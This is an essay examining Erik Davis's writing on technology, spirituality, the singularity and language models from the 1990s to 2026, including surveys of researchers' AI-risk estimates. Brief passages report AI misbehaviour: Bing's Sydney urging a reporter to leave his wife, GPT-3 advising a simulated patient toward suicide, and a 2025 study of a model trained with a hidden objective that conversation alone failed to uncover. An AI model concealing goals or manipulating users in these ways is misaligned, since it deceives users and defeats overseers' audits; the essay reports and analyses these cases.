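If the dominant stories mostly serve competition and control, Davis hopes people will expand what the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk calls "anthropotechnics", the practices and training by which people shape themselves. Sloterdijk set out the idea in *You Must Change Your Life* (2009). He defines practice as anything that makes a person better able to do the same thing next time, so he puts monks, athletes and musicians in one history. One of his examples is Carl Hermann Unthan, who was born without arms and became a concert violinist by playing with his feet. Sloterdijk uses "vertical tension" to mean the pull people feel toward a higher standard than they now meet. Davis writes that rational calculation should never tame this pull.

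Davis held most of these ideas before he had Sloterdijk's term for them. In the 1998 interview he described modern spiritual practice as based more on techniques than on beliefs, and predicted that a wired culture would value anything that refines attention. He was practicing meditation and breathwork himself. He also expected virtual reality, group software and advanced biofeedback to become "platforms" for consciousness. He does not repeat that hope in the 2015 afterword.

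The recommendation is too broad to separate Davis from the people he distrusts. Smart drugs and brain implants also change human beings, and Sloterdijk had used the term in a 1999 lecture on genetic engineering that caused an uproar in Germany. Max More, the Extropian who took Davis for an opponent, could have accepted the recommendation as it stands. Davis and More even agree that the process has no end. Davis recalled the Buddha's comparison of his path to a raft, and told Sirius that "we never get to the other side" and that the raft leaks.

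Davis objects to technologies that only make people better at achieving the aims they already have, and he prefers practices that change what people notice and want. But a company can offer its staff meditation classes to get more work out of them, and a patient can use an implant to recover a lost sense. Judging a technique therefore requires asking in each case what it is for and who chose it, which Davis does not do.

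### Forecasts and their meaning

Davis never applies this argument to the singularity, so we can only infer from his text how well it would work there. It would do little to weaken a forecast of machine intelligence. Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human-level ability by a particular date, and tests can settle whether they do. The forecast's resemblance to a religious hope doesn't make it false. Neither does the fact that people constructed the trend lines behind it, since people also constructed every objection to those trend lines.

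The argument is more damaging to the claims believers add to the forecast. Kurzweil promised that the singularity would fulfill the human era, which no measurement of computing power can show. Mind uploading raises the same problem. Engineers might one day build a program that talks and remembers exactly as a dead woman did, but whether she has survived depends on what a self is. Anyone who answers that she was information all along has adopted a view of what a human being is, and Davis's point about worldviews fully applies to that view.

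Stories can also affect whether a forecast comes true. Davis writes that the realities people fashion feed back on them as stories, "shaping us in turn". If engineers and investors believe that superhuman machines are coming, they may fund the work that produces them, which makes the outcome partly a choice. In an interview summarized by Mars Hill Audio (1999), Davis worried about people who see technological progress as human destiny and so ignore the ecological and social harm it does. That worry applies to the singularity whether or not the predicted dates are right.

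### From the Cyberthon to the analog sunset

Davis opens the afterword by admitting, slightly pained, that the early 1990s were the most vital and imaginative cultural period he has enjoyed. In 1990, captivated by David Lynch's television series *Twin Peaks*, he wrote an article predicting that digital channels and interactive media would break the power of the big networks and "savage" consensus reality, the view of the world that a society takes for granted.

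Davis's "real initiation" was the Cyberthon, a virtual reality gathering that the Whole Earth organization held in San Francisco in October 1990. The speakers included Timothy Leary, McKenna and the novelist Bruce Sterling. Davis tried on the data-glove equipment of Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, and toured a NASA laboratory with John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead. He had flown in from New York but was born in the Bay Area, and the visit felt like "a strange kind of homecoming". Three years later he got a dial-up account and met a group of anarchist pagans in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Those years, he writes, were "by far, the most fun I ever had online".

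Davis doesn't entirely trust the memory. He says the sense of possibility may only have reflected his youth, and the joke that the sixties had turned out to be the nineties left out the money behind the later decade.

The mood has changed by the last paragraph, where Davis is still amazed by "our realtime science fiction" but also "profoundly alienated" by consumer technology, irritated by Silicon Valley's "fatuous and self-serving rhetoric" and horrified by the "corporatized surveillance state". He is sad that social media have helped so many people turn themselves into "steely self-promoting brands". Consensus reality had broken up much as he predicted in 1990, and in the passage on Slender Man he calls the folklore that now circulates in its place "viral and invasive".

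Davis already showed some of this distrust in 1998, when he told Sirius that advertising was "essentially a magical system of inducements" and that late capitalism was changing consciousness in a "mostly banal way". But the trickster, a figure of unplanned surprises, dominated that interview. The trickster does not appear in Afterword 2.0, where Davis writes instead about algorithmic controls, mass surveillance and "superwealthy agendas", all of which people plan. He had not dropped the older idea, since he applied it to Facebook in the Thompson interview of December 2014, but there he also said that surveillance and manipulation had become possible "on a level never imagined before". Earlier that year, in *The Dazed & Confused Interview* (Kretowicz, 2014), he had spoken of "digital invasion" and of wanting a utopian imagination that was "a little more embodied this time".

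Many other critics were moving in the same direction. Pridmore-Brown and Crockett's collection includes a 2014 essay in which the journalist Nicholas Carr expected the public to rebel against corporate surveillance, but in January 2017 the editors wrote, "Clearly, we haven't rebelled."

Davis's preference for a "middle way" between reason and mystery, or skepticism and sympathy, changed much less. In the book's introduction, quoted in the review *TechGnosis*, he calls technology "neither a devil nor an angel" and denies that it is simply a tool. On the WELL, he described himself as an observer who falls briefly into rapture and then comes back to describe it. He had wanted both atheist critics of cyberculture and intelligent New Age readers to love the book. In 2015 he recalls a massage therapist telling him that most people she knew were either retreating into local, offline lives or diving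 deeper into the network. He does neither, and describes himself as suspended in a "vexed limbo of bafflement, wonder, denial and despair". The afterword closes with vinyl records, Polaroids and the "analog sunset" that his generation has lived through.

A middle way can help people decide what to believe, such as how to treat a stranger's vision, but it is less useful against surveillance. Davis complains about companies and governments in the last paragraph, yet the remedy he offers is a set of practices for individuals. Meditation may help a person resist a manipulative feed, but it does not stop anyone from collecting the data. Davis concedes that anthropotechnics can seem "a thin hope indeed".

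Clinton Ignatov, who writes the website Concerned Netizen, makes a related complaint about the book's final chapter, "The Path Is a Network". He recommends *TechGnosis* warmly but thinks it "disastrously crashes and burns" at the end, where Davis suggests that a networked culture might accept and even celebrate its "common groundlessness". Ignatov replies that the machine is the ground. He argues that writers on cyberspace describe the worlds on the screen and the heavens above them but skip the hardware and software in between. He says they also leave out the free software movement, which used copyright licenses to guarantee people the right to read and change the programs they run. He suggests that everyone learn how computers work, and compares the effect to learning how a film crew makes a movie, after which the movie no longer seems a world complete in itself.

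Davis left this out on purpose, saying on the WELL that he stayed on the surface of technologies because "that's where the images breed". The choice suits a history of fantasies, but it gave him little to offer readers who wanted more control over their machines. Ignatov's proposal also has a weakness. Pridmore-Brown and Crockett cite the sociologist Michael S. Evans, who objects that technical knowledge is of little use in daily life and that companies can track and nudge people faster than people can respond. Free software depends less on users becoming experts, because its licenses also protect those who don't read the code.

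## What Davis has said about AI and the singularity since 2015

Since at least 2021, Davis has written in his newsletter, Burning Shore, about language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In the newsletter he argues against belief in the singularity, which he had not done in the afterword. His mood goes from fascination to alarm to something like grief, although he was gloomy about AI earlier than he later remembered.

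### GPT-3 as an oracle

K Allado-McDowell, the founder of a Google program for artists, wrote *Pharmako-AI* (2020) with OpenAI's model GPT-3. Allado-McDowell typed in prose each day for about two weeks and let the model continue it. The title alludes to the Greek *pharmakon*, meaning both poison and cure. Davis later gave the impression that he had reviewed the book around the end of 2022, but the review seems to date from 2021. In it he writes that GPT-3, which came out in 2020, appeared "last year", and he mentions the book's recent American launch, which Gaian Systems' *The Infra-Human* dates to April 1, 2021.

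Davis also tried GPT-3. He gave it some ideas about free speech and got back a competent essay on Greece and Rome, followed by a rant that nobody owns words. The change of voice set off an "agent-detecting animist hunch" that there was some sort of person in the text. He had predicted such feelings in 2015, when he called them anxious animism. He didn't trust the hunch. He wrote that GPT-3 "does not know how the world works", and in a trial as a medical chatbot it had advised a simulated patient to commit suicide.

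Davis preferred Allado-McDowell's comparison with an oracle. People can find meaning in Tarot cards without believing that a spirit arranged them, and they can read GPT-3's text in the same way. The comparison is good, partly because it shows that if the reader supplies the meaning, a useful reading is not evidence that GPT-3 has a mind.

Davis thought it "foolish to put our hopes in an AI God" but wanted people to risk close dealings with AI, as well as with animals, plants and even "incorporeal entities". If they didn't, he expected AI to become an instrument of domination. In replies to readers under the review, he said he was mostly pessimistic about technology and believed that "the genie is not going back into the bottle".

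### The alarm of April 2023

In February 2023 Davis and Allado-McDowell discussed Allado-McDowell's next book at the Berkeley Alembic, an event that DoubleBlind recorded. On April 11, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Davis published *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (Burning Shore, 2023). He wrote that he had known for years that some people feared AI might destroy humanity, but had taken this for "a species of Silicon Valley hype" or a delusion of Effective Altruists, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Six months of reading had left him badly frightened. He compared his urge to warn people to early 2020, when some were already lecturing their relatives about hand sanitizer.

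Davis's essay was about the prospect that language models would make society and even private experience "highly weird". He deliberately left out predictions of how AI might kill people. He told the essay's readers that the unraveling of consensus reality was one of his biggest concerns. He took his three senses of "weird" from *High Weirdness* (2019), his book on the visionary experiences of Philip K. Dick, Terence McKenna and Robert Anton Wilson.

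The word "myth" can describe a kind of story. One such story that Davis found people applying to AI is that of the golem, a clay servant brought to life by holy names. In one version, a rabbi orders his golem to fetch water and wakes up in a flood because it doesn't know when to stop. Davis saw the same plot in a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips without limit. AI researchers use such stories too. In a questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system told to optimize a few things will often push everything else to extremes, and he likens this to the sorcerer's apprentice. Of the researchers who answered, 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Russell's argument doesn't depend on the fairy tale, so the myth is no reason to dismiss it.

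Davis also used "weird" in the sense that describes people on the margins, applying it to both the chatbots' personas and the engineers who build them. He expected marketing and users' desires to make machines appear sentient well before any machine was. He listed psychedelics, polyamory, Burning Man and transhumanism as parts of the engineers' culture, but admitted that nobody could say how this culture shapes the technology.

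Finally, reality itself can be weird without anything supernatural, as quantum physics is. Davis applied this to language models because engineers understand their operating principles but cannot explain many of their results. This is the least convincing of his three applications, because research can reduce ignorance of why a program did something, whereas quantum physics stays strange even when physicists predict an experiment perfectly.

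### Tricksters and parrots

In February 2023 Bing's Sydney persona told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, pointed out that Roose had asked about its "shadow self" and that the system had learned from countless stories how such a scene should go. Davis drew a more general conclusion, that a chatbot simulates the character it predicts the user wants, so there is "no getting to the bottom" of it. In his view, asking it about its secret goals or its reasoning only produces more performance. He again invoked the trickster Hermes, this time as "a bullshitter and a thief".

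This has held up well as advice about interviewing chatbots. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. But the result also counts against the idea that there is nothing hidden to find. Davis was inconsistent about this, writing later in the essay that "something abstract and alien will be growing behind the mask". The two views are compatible if he means that a chatbot has no secret person inside it but may still have goals.

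The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that stitch words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Critics who use it warn that people who see chatbots as persons are falling for a trick, and some add that talk of existential risk is part of the sales pitch. Davis agreed that there was plenty of hype and that the current methods might hit a limit, but he answered that the phrase leaves out what language models reveal about language. Post-structuralist philosophers had long argued that language is partly alien to its speakers, because they inherit its patterns and never fully control them. A machine that runs on those patterns therefore raises questions about human speakers too. Davis added that the critics had little chance of stopping AI, since they relied on a humanism that was already dissolving.

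The last point concerns the critics' influence, and they could be right without having any. People's lack of full control over language also doesn't mean that a program understands it. Davis is stronger against the opposite mistake. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Davis was willing to believe that brains make statistical guesses, but insisted that "a statistical parrot that's awake" is very different from one that isn't. This separates what a system can do from whether it feels anything. "Stochastic parrot" is now a poor guide to what the models can do, and in September 2026 Altman was calling the latest ones "superhuman in many of their capabilities" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

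Davis partly reversed himself two weeks after the essay, in *The Weird and the Banal* (Burning Shore, 2023). He noted that statistical models in policing repeat old assumptions and that a chatbot shuffles an existing deck of cards, so AI might produce "a blizzard of mediocre approximations" instead of anything strange. He left open whether it would widen human possibilities for anyone but investors.

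### The rapture and the public lands

Davis objected to singularity belief most directly in the April 2023 essay. He wrote that many AI developers have "fatalistic convictions about an on-rushing Singularity". He did not want people with such ideas to manage the release of AI, just as he did not want public land managed by Christians who neglect conservation because they expect Christ to lift them to heaven in the rapture. Someone who thinks the end is fixed and near has little reason to preserve anything or to slow down.

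This argument about stewardship would apply even if the singularity were coming. It depends on what a believer takes to be fated, not on the likeness to religion, since a secular fatalist would be just as careless. A person who expects a flood can still build a levee, and some of the people most convinced that superhuman AI is close are campaigning to stop it.

Altman is Davis's main example. In the essay "The Merge", Altman wrote that humans would either become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out what a successful merger with machines looks like. Davis concluded that Altman had decided the AI "inevitably wins", but this overstates Altman's position. Altman treated the arrival of such machines as settled but left both outcomes open.

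Davis says the rapture scenario "actually happened" when Ronald Reagan made James Watt his Secretary of the Interior. The record doesn't support this. At a House committee hearing in February 1981, a congressman asked Watt whether some resources should be saved for future generations. Watt said yes, and added that he did not know "how many future generations we can count on before the Lord returns", so resources had to be managed with enough skill to leave what those generations would need. He treated his uncertainty about the date as a reason for care. In 2004 and 2005 a made-up quotation circulated in which Watt told Congress that Christ would return after the last tree was felled. The journalist Bill Moyers repeated it and later apologized to Watt.

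Watt pushed hard to open federal land and coastal waters to mining and drilling, so environmentalists had good reason to oppose him. But many officials with no interest in the rapture have wanted the same, so his policies are poor evidence that theology motivated him. Davis had repeated a modern legend about Watt. His argument doesn't depend on Watt, but without him it has no historical example to support it.

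### Why developers keep going

Klein interviewed Davis on his podcast on May 2, 2023 (Ezra's Bookshelf, *The Culture Creating A.I. Is Weird. Here's Why That Matters*, 2023). According to New York Times Opinion's description of the episode, they discussed how Silicon Valley's culture had changed the course of AI, whether this was a "sorcerer's apprentice moment", and why developers keep building something they think may destroy humanity.

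In his essay, Davis wrote that almost half of AI developers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI "will kill us all", and still go to work. He suggested that existential risk might be "the ultimate thrill". The number almost certainly comes from AI Impacts, a research group that contacted about 4,271 people in the summer of 2022 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) responded. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

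The respondents were published researchers, who may or may not have been building leading systems. They estimated the chance of the worst outcome, of which extinction was only an example, if such machines came to exist. Their estimates varied widely. The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents said zero.

A simpler explanation than thrill-seeking, based on the same answers, is that people who expect more good than harm have reason to keep working, even if others think the gamble indefensible. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, against 14% for an extremely bad one. Most also wanted more caution, since 69% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

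AI Impacts repeated its survey in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 38% now gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, though the proportion was somewhat higher when questions asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project's leader responds to the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The leader says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

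*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a narrower measure. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. These results cannot show whether researchers have grown more worried since 2022, because the institute asked different people a different question. They do show that the experts think the danger depends heavily on how fast AI progresses, which is a reason to take Davis's wish for brakes seriously.

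### Fate or a race?

In 2023 Davis could not imagine why anyone with real power over AI "wouldn't slam on the brakes". By 2026 some of the people with that power were discussing a slowdown. In September the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

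On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

People who think the outcome is fated have no reason to want an antitrust waiver, so the charge of fatalism mostly fails as a description of what these leaders and employees believed in 2026. Yet both companies had gone on to build models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and a company can support a slowdown publicly without slowing down. Competition explains this better than fatalism does, because a company that expects its rivals to continue may conclude that stopping alone would change nothing. The difference matters because the remedy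 for fatalism is persuasion, whereas competitors need an agreement or a law that binds them all.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released.

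Davis was sometimes more fatalistic than the people he criticized. He had said that the genie would stay out of the bottle and that the critics of AI could not stop it. In October 2023 he learned that *TechGnosis* was in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated texts that Meta and other companies had used to train language models. Other authors were suing, but Davis felt "more ironically resigned than aggrieved", partly because he had spent years downloading pirated books and music himself. He recognized the "huge distinction" between his own collecting and a corporation's, but described his reaction as "a fatalism not unmixed with a perverse pleasure". He used to joke that he was writing for some future robot historian, and now language models had been trained on his book. His resignation is understandable, since he could do nothing about one data set, but he had found the same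 kind of resignation very sad in Altman.

### "Existential"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential* (Burning Shore, June 18, 2026), Davis builds on the second half of the definition. If a drastic loss of human potential counts, someone has to say which parts of humanity must survive. He mentions a newspaper columnist who called cosmetic surgery an "existential threat" to acting because it leaves film stars unable to move their faces, and he asks where to draw the line. Chatbot lovers, the end of the undergraduate essay and pressure to edit embryos' genes might all qualify as existential threats. He thinks each raises the question of what a human being is, and that no one can discuss the risks properly without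 facing that question.

Davis is right about lost potential, but his point doesn't extend to extinction, because people can object to being killed without first agreeing on a theory of human nature. He also moves further from Bostrom than he acknowledges. Bostrom's paper counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never develops into something posthuman. Davis shares Bostrom's fear that technology will remake people in too few ways, but Bostrom also feared that it might not remake them at all.

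In 2015 Davis recommended anthropotechnics, or self-shaping, but he now writes of it as something he has largely lost. He still thinks human nature is open, and cites the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, whose God tells Adam to trace the outlines of his own nature. People once did this through art, religion, politics and philosophy. Davis now writes of "technology's usurpation" of those forms through devices, treatments and "the corporations that ruthlessly implement them". His examples include longevity medicine, much of it only for the very rich, and the thousands of people in San Francisco who spend every waking hour at a screen managing AI agents. Such products are built around one idea of what a human being should be and shut out others.

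This fixes a weakness in the afterword, because Davis can now ask who controls a technique and whether it leaves people free to choose another. He values "wrestling" with freedom, anxiety and choice, as the existentialists did, but doesn't propose a practice or a policy.

He had planned to write about those thinkers, and about the Beats and psychedelic rebels who lived under the threat of the bomb. He dropped the idea because readers could get a passable version from a language model. In 2023 he had told readers he could imagine reworking first drafts by GPT, and had rather liked the idea that its "plausible but not excellent" imitations would push him to be more creative. By 2026 the spread of machine-written text had left him "confused and rudderless", and after forty years as a writer he was no longer sure how or whether to go on.
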